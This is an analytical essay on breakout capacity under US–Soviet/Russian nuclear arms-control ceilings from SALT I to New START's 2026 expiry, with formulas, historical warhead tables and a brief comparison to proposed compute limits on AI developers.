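# Breakout capacity under numerical ceilings on nuclear launchers and warheads, and the same problem in limits on AI

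## Nuclear ceilings and the AI limits compared with them

Nuclear arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia (until 1991, the Soviet Union) have relied mainly on ceilings, which are numerical limits on things each side can count, such as missiles, their launchers, or warheads. A state can stay under a ceiling and still gain capability by rearranging its forces. It can also keep equipment in reserve that would let it exceed the ceiling quickly, an ability specialists call breakout capacity. Proposals to set numerical limits on artificial intelligence, for example by capping the computation used to train a model, face both problems.

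The US Air Force, for example, keeps 400 land-based Minuteman III missiles in underground silos, each carrying one nuclear warhead. About half of them could carry three, according to *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group that tracks nuclear arsenals. The missiles originally did carry three. The United States reduced the load to one to comply with New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. If 200 of the missiles went back to three warheads, the force would carry 800 warheads instead of 400. The Air Force would need no new missiles or silos, so the missile count would stay at 400.

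The Air Force has deliberately kept this option open. It occasionally test-launches a Minuteman III with several unarmed re-entry vehicles, the shells that hold warheads. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes these launches as a way to maintain and signal the ability to put multiple warheads on each missile. After New START expired in February 2026, the command in charge of the missiles said it was prepared to load more warheads if directed, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

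### Missiles, launchers and warheads

A strategic delivery vehicle is a long-range missile or heavy bomber that carries nuclear weapons to its target. The missiles are either intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are launched from land, or submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The 1979 SALT II treaty (text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists) set the threshold for "intercontinental" at 5,500 kilometers, the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union. Weapons of shorter range are called "non-strategic" or "tactical". They include the roughly 100 American nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, which New START did not limit.

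A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a missile is fired. Treaties distinguish launchers from missiles because a launcher can be empty and a missile can be in storage. The United States has 450 ICBM silos for its 400 deployed missiles, and it keeps the other 50 "warm", meaning they can be loaded with stored missiles. A bomber needs no separate launcher, so negotiators have counted the aircraft itself.

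The warhead is the nuclear explosive. On a ballistic missile, it travels inside a re-entry vehicle, which protects it as it comes back through the atmosphere. Each re-entry vehicle holds one warhead, so inspectors can count warheads by counting re-entry vehicles. Some missiles carry several re-entry vehicles that can each go to a different target, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The missiles on American submarines can carry up to eight warheads each and now carry an average of four or five.

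Both countries spread their weapons over land, sea and air, in what is known as the triad. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox 2026), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the American sea and air legs. Fourteen Ohio-class submarines have 20 usable launch tubes each, or 280 in all, but in 2022 the State Department reported missiles in only 220 of them. These missiles carry about 970 warheads. The air leg has 60 nuclear-capable bombers, 43 of which count as deployed. A B-2 can carry 16 bombs and a B-52H can carry 20 cruise missiles, though in peacetime the weapons normally stay in storage.

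Russia has the same three legs in different proportions. Knox uses 2025 estimates of 878 Russian warheads on land-based missiles, 640 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. About half of Russia's deployed strategic warheads are on land-based missiles, while the United States has more than half at sea. In a crisis, silos are more vulnerable to attack than submarines and bombers because their positions never change. Bombers can also turn around after takeoff, whereas missiles cannot be called back after launch.

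Arms-control texts also distinguish deployed weapons, which are mounted and ready for use, from non-deployed ones, which are in storage, in repair or empty. Under New START, a launcher counted as deployed only when it held a missile, according to a treaty summary by the U.S. Department of Defense. An empty submarine tube was a non-deployed launcher, and a nuclear-capable bomber at a repair plant was a non-deployed bomber.

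For warheads the distinction covers a large part of each arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates:

- The United States has 1,670 deployed strategic warheads, the 100 tactical bombs in Europe and 1,930 warheads in reserve, for a military stockpile of 3,700.
- Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and 2,604 in reserve or otherwise non-deployed, for a stockpile of 4,400.

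Each country therefore has more usable warheads in storage than deployed. (The American figure for deployed strategic warheads includes about 300 at bomber bases, so it can exceed the treaty limit of 1,550 without a violation.) The estimates of the US arsenal are quite reliable. The Federation estimated the stockpile for September 2023 at 3,708 warheads, and the US government later disclosed that it was 3,748. Russia releases much less information, so the estimates of its arsenal are less certain.

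### The agreements from SALT I to New START

Talks on strategic arms began in November 1969. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, the two governments went on to sign six agreements capping long-range offensive forces, four of which entered into force. The agreements take their names from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT).

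| Agreement and year of signature | What it capped | Numbers | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | ICBM silos, submarine launch tubes, modern missile submarines | US: 1,054 silos, 710 tubes, 44 submarines. USSR: 1,618 silos, 950 tubes, 62 submarines | Yes: October 1972 to October 1977 |
| SALT II, 1979 | ICBM launchers, submarine launch tubes and heavy bombers together | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | No |
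| START I, 1991 | Deployed delivery vehicles; warheads under the treaty's counting rules | 1,600 delivery vehicles; 6,000 warheads | Yes: December 1994 to December 2009 |
| START II, 1993 | Deployed warheads, with a ban on land-based missiles with MIRVs | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads | No |
| SORT (Moscow Treaty), 2002 | Deployed warheads | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | Yes: June 2003 to February 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads; deployed delivery vehicles; deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 1,550; 700; 800 | Yes: February 2011 to February 2026 |

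Two other treaties worked differently. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defensive interceptors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them.

Adding the SALT I limits on silos and submarine tubes overstates how many launchers each side was allowed. The United States had 656 submarine tubes in 1972 and could go to 710 only by retiring 54 older ICBM launchers, according to the account reproduced by The Aerospace Corporation (2021). Its maximum was therefore 1,710 launchers, although the two ceilings sum to 1,764. The Soviet Union had to make similar replacements to go from 740 tubes to 950.

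SALT II initially limited each side to 2,400 delivery vehicles, and the limit was to drop to 2,250 in 1981, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Soviet/Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. President Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still pledged to respect its terms, but President Reagan ended the American commitment in May 1986. Both countries' legislatures approved START II, but the Russian parliament made its entry into force depend on changes to the ABM Treaty that the US Senate never ratified. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 ended START II.

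The unit counted changed over these four decades. The agreements of the 1970s capped launchers and, in SALT II, bombers. START I added a ceiling on warheads, SORT limited only warheads, and New START went back to limiting both. The warhead figures in different rows are not strictly comparable because the parties used different counting rules. None of the agreements required either side to destroy a warhead. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that a START III should address warhead destruction and set a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 deployed warheads, but those negotiations never started.

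### New START's limits and its expiry

New START placed three ceilings on each side. Article II, in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, a copy of the text from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists them as follows:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, deployed SLBMs and deployed heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and counted for those bombers
- 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers

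The same article left each party free to decide the composition of its own force.

When the two presidents set the terms of the negotiation in July 2009, they planned only two limits, one on delivery vehicles (between 500 and 1,100) and one on warheads (between 1,500 and 1,675). The negotiators later added the third ceiling to cap non-deployed launchers and bombers as well. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, they wanted to stop either side from keeping a large number of empty launchers that it could fill quickly. A side with 700 deployed delivery vehicles could thus have only 100 non-deployed launchers and bombers. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or spare missiles, although each spare missile had to carry a unique identifier and stay at specified sites.

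Both countries had seven years to comply, and both announced that they had done so by February 5, 2018. The last American declaration, for March 1, 2023, listed 1,419 warheads and 662 deployed missiles and bombers, both under the ceilings.

New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but the United States and Russia halted them during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to the numerical limits. As far as anyone outside Russia can tell, it mostly did. American reports found no large-scale activity above the limits, though one said that Russia may have exceeded the warhead ceiling by a small number during parts of 2024. NTI's *The End of New START* points out that the United States could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit without inspectors on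 Russian bases. For the treaty's last three years, the evidence came from satellites and other intelligence, which are much better for counting silos than for counting the warheads inside a missile's nose cone.

New START permitted a single extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but his administration gave no formal answer. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Russia's Foreign Ministry said both parties were free to choose their next steps, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said an agreement without China was impossible, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. China has more than 600 warheads and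 argues that the two larger powers should cut first.

The Federation of American Scientists calls this the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped strategic nuclear weapons, which slightly overstates earlier treaty coverage. SALT I expired in 1977 and START I took effect only in 1994. In between, the two governments relied on political pledges.

No successor has followed. Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no concrete arms-control agreement.

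### The quantities that AI limits would cap

Ceilings on AI would apply to less familiar quantities. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and some laws already use it to decide which developers have extra duties. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and an instance is one running copy of a model. An inspector could in principle count each of these, as with silos, but a developer could stay under a limit on any one of them while its systems became more capable. It might train a model of the same size with better methods, let the model work longer on each problem, or run many more copies at once. Idle chips and a finished model would also serve as a reserve, because the developer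 could start new instances quickly, without building anything, if a limit on running copies lapsed. The comparison is weaker when it comes to maximum capacity, because engineers know that an American submarine missile holds at most eight warheads, but nobody has established a similar maximum for the capability that a developer can get from a given amount of computation.

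## What breakout means and how it is measured

Suppose a treaty limits a country to 100 missiles and 120 warheads. The country has 100 missiles, each carrying one warhead but with room for three, and another 150 warheads in storage. It could strengthen its force by reconfiguration, covert violation, breakout or new production.

Reconfiguration is a lawful change in the make-up of a force that raises its capability without exceeding the ceiling. The country could load 20 more warheads and stop at 120, or it could replace old missiles with more accurate ones. Real treaties have left far more room than this. In 1990, Washington and Moscow were still negotiating START I, with its nominal ceiling of 6,000 warheads. The proposed rules for counting bomber weapons would have let the two sides lawfully deploy several thousand more, according to *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by the US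 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment on how the United States could monitor Soviet compliance.

In a covert violation, the country exceeds the ceiling while claiming to respect it. It might secretly load 60 stored warheads and keep declaring 100. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) considered several such schemes, including loading missiles with more warheads than Moscow had declared and hiding undeclared missiles in storage. American intelligence could count deployed silo-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers with "virtual certainty", but it could not confirm a Soviet declaration that every deployed SS-N-18 submarine missile carried only three warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw little military benefit in such cheating.

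In a more recent case, the State Department disclosed in 2026 that Russia had likely exceeded New START's central limits more than once, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Virginia think tank. If that is right, Russia violated the treaty but did not break out, because it was still promising to keep to the limits.

Breakout is a rapid move above a ceiling after the limit is violated, renounced or allowed to lapse. The country in the example could announce that it was leaving the treaty and start loading all 150 stored warheads. It would not need secrecy, and it could move quickly because the missiles and warheads already exist. The preparations can be lawful. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that START I would probably not limit the production and storage of silo-based missiles, and that it would let some missiles carry fewer warheads than they had carried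 in tests. Either could support a "later, overt breakout".

A country may also prefer lawful preparation to cheating. *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020) reports that in 2010 American intelligence agencies thought Russia was unlikely to cheat on the treaty's warhead limit because it could legally prepare for uploading. Uploading means putting warheads back on missiles that carry fewer than they can hold. Smith worked on the treaty for the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time.

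New production means building additional missiles, submarines or warheads. It is usually much slower than uploading. Russia needs seven to eight years to build each Borei-class submarine, according to Grajewski (2026) in *Nuclear breakdown*. New production is also much more expensive. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2020 that loading American forces up to 3,500 warheads, the START II limit, would cost the Defense Department about $100 million as a one-time expense. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) cites this estimate in favor of uploading. Knox expects new warheads and delivery systems beyond current plans to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

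A country can combine these methods. Smith describes a scenario in which Russia secretly builds mobile launchers in ordinary truck-trailer factories and, in a crisis, pairs them with spare missiles that New START let it store without limit. This would combine a covert violation, in the launchers, with a lawful reserve of missiles. Idle factories are another mixed case. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the United States could keep plants able to build forces beyond the treaty limits, as insurance against a Soviet breakout. The weapons would still be new production, but they would arrive sooner than if the government had to build the plants first.

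### How specialists define breakout

Specialists disagree about whether breakout has to be illegal. Knox defines it as a rapid change in nuclear forces, in violation of a treaty, that would put the other side at a strategic disadvantage. Russian officials used the word more broadly in talks near the end of the George W. Bush administration. The American proposal would have limited only deployed strategic warheads, leaving each side free to keep any number of delivery vehicles and reserve warheads. Moscow objected that a side could leave the treaty and then rapidly expand its forces, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future*. Such an expansion need not be illegal, because a side can lawfully leave a treaty under its withdrawal clause.

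Some American officials have used the term "breakout" where there was no ceiling. In August 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then the head of US Strategic Command, said China was carrying out a "strategic breakout". He acknowledged that no doctrine or manual defined the phrase. *Statement of Charles A. Richard* (2022), his testimony to the Senate, defined it as a rapid expansion of military capabilities, in quality and quantity, that makes a new strategy possible and forces the Defense Department to change its plans immediately. His evidence included three new Chinese missile fields with about 120 silos each. No treaty limits Chinese nuclear forces, so in the terms used here the expansion is unusually fast new production.

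Grajewski also uses the term "strategic breakout", but more narrowly. Russia may now put more warheads on its existing missiles, and she calculates that loading two more on half of them could add more than 500. She does not consider this a strategic breakout, even combined with the other adjustments she expects from Russia. Under the broader definition, it would be one if Russia did it quickly and exceeded the old ceiling.

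For measurement the broad definition works best. The same crews would load the same warheads onto the same missiles whether a government had violated the treaty, withdrawn from it or waited for it to expire. Whether the result would give either side an advantage is a separate question, and a definition that includes the advantage would settle it in advance. (In discussions of nuclear proliferation, "breakout time" has a different meaning: how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for its first bomb.)

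### Calculating breakout capacity and breakout time

Breakout capacity is the number of units a party could add above its present force from means it already holds. For warheads, it is the smaller of two numbers:

Breakout capacity = the smaller of (empty places on existing delivery vehicles) and (compatible warheads in storage)

In the example, each of the 100 missiles carries one warhead and has room for two more, which makes 200 empty places. Only 150 warheads are in storage, so the breakout capacity is 150. Loading them all would increase the force from 100 warheads to 250.

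Breakout time is the time needed to add a stated number of units. It starts with preparation, when the country trains crews, readies equipment and moves warheads to the missile bases. After that, crews can load only so many warheads a month:

Breakout time = preparation time + (warheads to add ÷ warheads loaded per month)

If preparation takes three months and crews then load 10 warheads a month, adding 150 warheads takes 18 months from the decision. The number added by an earlier date is the smallest of three quantities: the empty places, the stored warheads, and the loading rate multiplied by the months since preparation ended. One year after the decision, crews have been loading for nine months and have added 90 warheads.

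The table changes one input at a time. All times run from the decision, and preparation takes three months except in the last row.

| Change to the example | Empty places | Warheads in storage | Breakout capacity | Months to add them all | Added after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 150 | 150 | 18 | 90 |
| More warheads in storage | 200 | 250 | 200 | 23 | 90 |
| Fewer warheads in storage | 200 | 50 | 50 | 8 | 50 |
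| Missiles hold two warheads instead of three | 100 | 150 | 100 | 13 | 90 |
| Crews load 30 a month | 200 | 150 | 150 | 8 | 150 |
| Preparation takes nine months | 200 | 150 | 150 | 24 | 30 |

With 100 more warheads in storage, the country could eventually add only 50 more than before, because it would then run out of places. It would gain nothing in the first year, because the crews could not work any faster. Faster crews would leave the final total at 150, but the country would reach it ten months sooner. An estimate of breakout capacity is therefore of little use in a crisis that lasts a few weeks unless it comes with a breakout time.

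Preparation also affects warning time, which is the part of the breakout time that remains after the other side notices. If the country in the example hid its three months of preparation and its rival detected the first loading, the rival would have 15 months before the buildup was complete, or five if crews loaded 30 a month. When the US Senate approved New START in 2010, it required the president to certify every year that American monitoring could give timely warning of Russian preparations to break out.

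Breakout capacity is measured from the present force, which may be below the ceiling. In the example, loading the first 20 warheads only brings the country up to its limit of 120, so it is reconfiguration, while the other 130 would exceed the limit. Similarly, the United States was 131 warheads below the limit in its last declaration under New START.

The calculation is harder for real forces because warheads and missiles come in different types. If only 60 of the 150 stored warheads fitted the missiles in the example, the breakout capacity would be 60. The number of places can also depend on the warhead. Knox writes that a Minuteman III can carry either one W87 warhead or up to three W78s. Analysts therefore have to compare places and warheads for each type of weapon before adding up the results. Otherwise they might count spare bomber weapons as able to fill empty places on submarine missiles.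 Loading times also differ, and Knox expects an American buildup to take weeks for bombers, months for submarines and years for land-based missiles.

The formula counts warheads that are ready at the same time, so it leaves out reloading. A mobile launcher can fire its missile and then take another. According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, negotiators of earlier treaties accepted that reloading might take less than four hours. A country with many spare missiles could therefore fire more warheads during a war than its launchers hold at any one time.

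### Cases that test the definitions

An empty silo adds to breakout capacity only if the country also has a missile to put in it. If the country in the example had ten empty silos and four spare missiles that could carry three warheads each, it would gain room for 12 more warheads, but its breakout capacity would remain 150 because it would have no warheads left to load. Refilling silos also differs from simple uploading in the time it takes. The Federation of American Scientists thinks refilling the 50 "warm" American silos would probably take several years. An estimate of American breakout capacity should include these silos, with a long breakout time.

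When a bomber's weapons are stored at its base, its breakout capacity depends on what counts as the present force. New START counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it carried or could carry, so neither loading a B-52H with 20 cruise missiles nor moving more weapons to its base from the central depot in New Mexico would have changed the treaty total. While the treaty was in force, both steps were reconfiguration. If the present force includes weapons at bomber bases, as in the Federation's figures, only the weapons in central storage add to breakout capacity. Counting only weapons already on the aircraft gives a higher breakout capacity for the same force, so estimates are comparable only if they use the same starting point.

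Converted launchers are harder to classify. To meet New START's limits, the United States disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each Ohio-class submarine, which removed them from the treaty count. Secretly restoring one while the treaty was in force would have been a covert violation. The Senate Intelligence Committee judged American ability to detect illegal restorations under START I to be high. Once the limits have ended, a restored tube adds to breakout capacity if the Navy has the parts, a spare missile and the warheads, and the repair work counts as preparation time. If the Navy had to order new parts or missiles, much of the work would be new production. A disabled tube adds nothing to the treaty total whether crews could reopen it in a month or never use it again, so the total doesn't show how much breakout capacity these tubes provide.

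Finally, a treaty may expire, as New START did in February 2026. Under Knox's definition, there can be no breakout after that date because there are no terms left to violate. Knox nevertheless warned that the two countries could then lawfully deploy thousands more weapons. Their missiles and stored warheads were the same the day after expiry as the day before. The broad definition counts a rapid move above the old ceiling as breakout whether or not the treaty is still in force. It does not cover slow increases. A country that added ten warheads a year would take 15 years to load 150, which would give its rival time to build new weapons. There is no agreed number of months that separates a rapid increase from a slow one.

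## Ceilings on launchers and the spread of multiple warheads

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 capped launchers because satellites could count them. Neither side could inspect the other's bases, so each checked compliance from space, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Satellite photographs show silos and submarines in port, but not the warheads inside a missile. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, still had to assume how many warheads each Soviet missile carried, because neither they nor American intelligence knew exactly.

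The Interim Agreement limited the United States to 1,054 silos and 710 submarine tubes, and the Soviet Union to 1,618 silos and 950 submarine tubes. Neither side could start building silos after July 1, 1972. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide their forces. The agreement also let each side modernize its missiles and replace them with new ones (Aerospace Corporation, *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America*, 2021).

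Washington accepted lower numbers because it had more warheads, more accurate missiles and a lead in MIRVs, according to OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a Pentagon history of the negotiations. The agreement limited none of these advantages, nor did it cover bombers, of which the United States also had more. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated it as President Nixon's national security adviser, later pointed out in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the American totals matched a force the Pentagon had chosen long before anyone thought of arms control.

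### Warhead growth under the Interim Agreement

The number of warheads on a country's missiles depends on two things:

Warheads = launchers × average warheads per launcher

SALT I fixed only the number of launchers. At the end of 1969 the United States had 1,710 missile launchers but 1,700 warheads on them, because ten missiles carried radio transmitters to send wartime launch orders instead of warheads. At the end of 1977 it still had 1,710 launchers, but they held 6,976 warheads, or about four each.

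The table uses estimates from Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987* and leaves out bombers. The Interim Agreement covered the five years from October 1972.

| End of year | US launchers | US missile warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
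| 1973 | 1,710 | 5,380 | 2,182 | 2,143 |
| 1974 | 1,710 | 5,768 | 2,266 | 2,227 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 2,358 | 2,649 |
| 1976 | 1,710 | 6,832 | 2,388 | 2,909 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |

Between the end of 1972 and the end of 1977, the number of American missile warheads rose by 73 percent and the number of Soviet ones by 83 percent. The number of Soviet launchers rose too, because the agreement allowed the Soviet Union to finish those under construction and replace old launchers with submarine tubes. Soviet warheads increased fastest after the agreement expired, when the number of launchers had stopped rising. The Soviet Union added more than 2,300 missile warheads in 1978 and 1979.

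Estimates that include bombers vary more. Norris and colleagues put the American total at 7,601 warheads in 1972 and 10,580 in 1977. Norris and Cochran's revised Soviet figures for those years are 2,550 and 4,518. The Pentagon published lower numbers at the time, partly because it counted fewer bomber weapons. It gave 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads for mid-1972, and 8,400 American and 3,300 Soviet warheads for September 1977.

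### How much of the growth was already planned

Most of the American increase came from programs that were under way before the signing in May 1972. The Air Force put its first Minuteman III missiles on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine with Poseidon missiles, which could carry ten or more warheads each, went on patrol in March 1971. The United States added roughly 5,300 missile warheads between 1969 and 1977, and about 2,300 of them were in place by the end of 1972. Much of the rest came from completing the same two deployments. The Air Force finished deploying its 550 Minuteman IIIs in July 1975, and with three warheads each, they carried 1,650 of its 2,144 land-based warheads.

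The Soviet Union also planned its multiple-warhead missiles before the agreement, but deployed them after it. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used archival documents to date the start of development to 1969 for the SS-18 and 1970 for the SS-17 and SS-19. The Soviet leadership had argued over whether to keep its vulnerable single-warhead missiles, and it decided to put multiple-warhead missiles in stronger silos so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. The first entered service in 1974. By 1978–79 the Soviet Union had almost 500 multiple-warhead ICBMs carrying more than 3,000 warheads.

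Some of the later growth did result from decisions made while SALT I was in force. In 1976, for example, Soviet designers began work on an improved SS-18 that carried ten warheads instead of eight. A program's starting date also does not determine how many missiles a government will buy.

A ban on MIRVs might have stopped both programs. The working paper *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* says that some in the State Department supported a ban, but the White House and the Pentagon opposed it. The paper argues that Nixon and Kissinger left MIRVs free to restore American nuclear superiority, and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009).

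In the spring of 1973, American officials considered several limits on MIRVs. Kissinger preferred to ban further MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left the United States with the 350 Minuteman IIIs it had already deployed and the Soviet Union with no multiple-warhead ICBMs. The Soviet Union had little reason to agree, and it successfully tested its first MIRV that August. The OSD Historical Office concludes that a freeze had no chance at that time.

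### The SS-19 and the meaning of "heavy"

American negotiators worried about the size of Soviet missiles as well as their number. The usual measure of a missile's payload is throw-weight, the combined weight of its re-entry vehicles, the device that releases and aims them, and any decoys or other aids for getting past defenses. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or bigger ones. Throw-weight reflects some of the differences in carrying capacity that a launcher count leaves out, but it does not measure accuracy.

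The largest Soviet missile in 1972 was the SS-9. To stop the Soviet Union from deploying more missiles of that size, SALT I prohibited converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. The negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States declared that it would treat as heavy any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest existing light missile, but the Soviet Union did not accept this definition.

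The two sides did agree not to increase the dimensions of a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent, but this allowed a much larger increase in volume. Widening a silo by 15 percent increases its volume by 32 percent, because volume grows with the square of the width (1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32). Making it 15 percent deeper as well would bring the increase to 52 percent.

The Soviet Union then replaced many of its light SS-11 missiles with the much larger SS-19, which fitted into a slightly enlarged SS-11 silo. The SS-19 carried six warheads that could go to separate targets, compared with one on the original SS-11. The Soviet Union eventually deployed 360 SS-19s, enough for 2,160 warheads in silos where single-warhead missiles would have carried 360.

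The SS-19 was a large case of reconfiguration, and the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that it had circumvented the safeguards the United States thought it had obtained. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical article in the CIA's files, called the deployment an obvious circumvention of the agreement. According to a 1978 press report, *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, the Carter administration nevertheless found no violation, because SALT I did not define "light" or "heavy". (The dispute was over the SS-19, although the report names the SS-18, which replaced the already heavy SS-9.) The administration's reading is legally stronger, because a definition declared by only one side does not bind the other.

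Some American officials wanted the next treaty to limit total throw-weight. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, argued that equal numbers of launchers would not protect American missiles if Soviet missiles could carry much more. Kissinger at one point favored a ceiling of 6.5 million pounds for each side, which would have required the Soviet Union to cut its launchers, especially those for the SS-9, but he doubted that American negotiators could get it. A ceiling at the Soviet level would have been easier to negotiate, but he thought it would do little for the United States.

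Pentagon analysts also saw a technical weakness in relying on throw-weight. A more accurate missile can destroy a silo with a smaller explosion, so better guidance would eventually reduce the need for heavy payloads. A country could then pose a greater threat to the other side's silos without adding throw-weight.

### SALT II's limits within limits

SALT II, signed in 1979, kept a ceiling on launchers and bombers but added lower sublimits for those that could carry many weapons. The numbers below come from the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) copy of the treaty, *Treaty Between the United States of America* (1979), and from NTI. "MIRVed" means equipped with MIRVs, and "cruise missiles" refers only to those with a range above 600 kilometers.

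| What the limit covered | Maximum | What it prevented | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ICBM and submarine launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | A larger total force | How many weapons each launcher or bomber carried |
| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with cruise missiles | 1,320 | Giving the whole force multiple warheads or cruise missiles | The balance between missiles and bombers |
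| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | Using all 1,320 places for missiles | The balance between land and sea, and more warheads on some missiles |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | Putting most MIRVs on land | Replacing missiles with ones that carried more warheads |

A country could reach all the sublimits with 820 MIRVed ICBMs, 380 MIRVed submarine missiles and 120 bombers with cruise missiles. The final ceiling of 2,250 would then leave room for 930 single-warhead missiles and bombers without cruise missiles.

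The treaty also gave each side "freedom to mix", the right to choose its own combination of weapons within these limits. The country in this example could replace 50 of its MIRVed ICBMs with 50 MIRVed submarine missiles, but not the reverse, because that would bring it to 870 MIRVed ICBMs. Neither side could build new silos, so the freedom mainly allowed a shift from land to sea and air. The United States had wanted this option because submarines were less vulnerable than silos. In 1973 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for more, including the right to replace submarine missiles and bombers with ICBMs.

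To limit warheads per launcher, SALT II barred each side from putting more re-entry vehicles on an existing type of ICBM than it had tested on that type. The maximum was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven but promised to deploy no more than three. Submarine-launched missiles could carry up to 14. The treaty counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as MIRVed, even if it carried a single warhead. START I later used a related approach to count warheads.

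Under these limits, a country that put all its permitted MIRVed missiles on submarines, with 14 warheads each, could have had 16,800 warheads at sea. Neither side came near that number. In 1985 the United States had about 5,800 warheads on its submarines.

SALT II dealt with the heavy-missile problem by defining a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the SS-19, the heaviest light missile already deployed. The treaty also capped the increase in a silo's volume at 32 percent of its 1972 size, which removed the ambiguity about enlarging both its width and its depth.

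Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, and it had to be a light one with no more than ten warheads. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from those of an existing type, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. Guidance was not on the list. The improved Soviet missiles that entered service from 1979 had almost unchanged frames but were considerably more accurate. In Podvig's data, an SS-19 warhead typically landed within 650 meters of its target in the original version and within 350 to 430 meters in the improved one. (These distances are the radius within which half the warheads are expected to land.)

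Several rules directly reduced breakout capacity. The ceilings counted launchers in storage or under repair, and the treaty banned systems for quickly reloading ICBM launchers and the storage of extra missiles at launch sites. It did not limit stored warheads. The ceilings also excluded the Soviet bomber known in the West as Backfire, after a long dispute over whether it was a heavy bomber.

### Did launcher ceilings drive the build-up?

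According to the OSD Historical Office, a central criticism of SALT was that it made the arms race worse. The agreements fixed the number of launchers but explicitly allowed modernization, so a government that wanted more warheads had to put more on each missile. Concentrating many warheads on vulnerable missiles also made a first strike more attractive.

The dates are evidence against the claim that SALT I, signed in 1972, caused the spread of MIRVs. The United States had held its missile launchers at 1,710 since 1967, though no treaty required it to, and it began deploying MIRVs in 1970. The Soviet Union chose its new missiles at about the same time. SALT I left both governments free to continue their MIRV programs.

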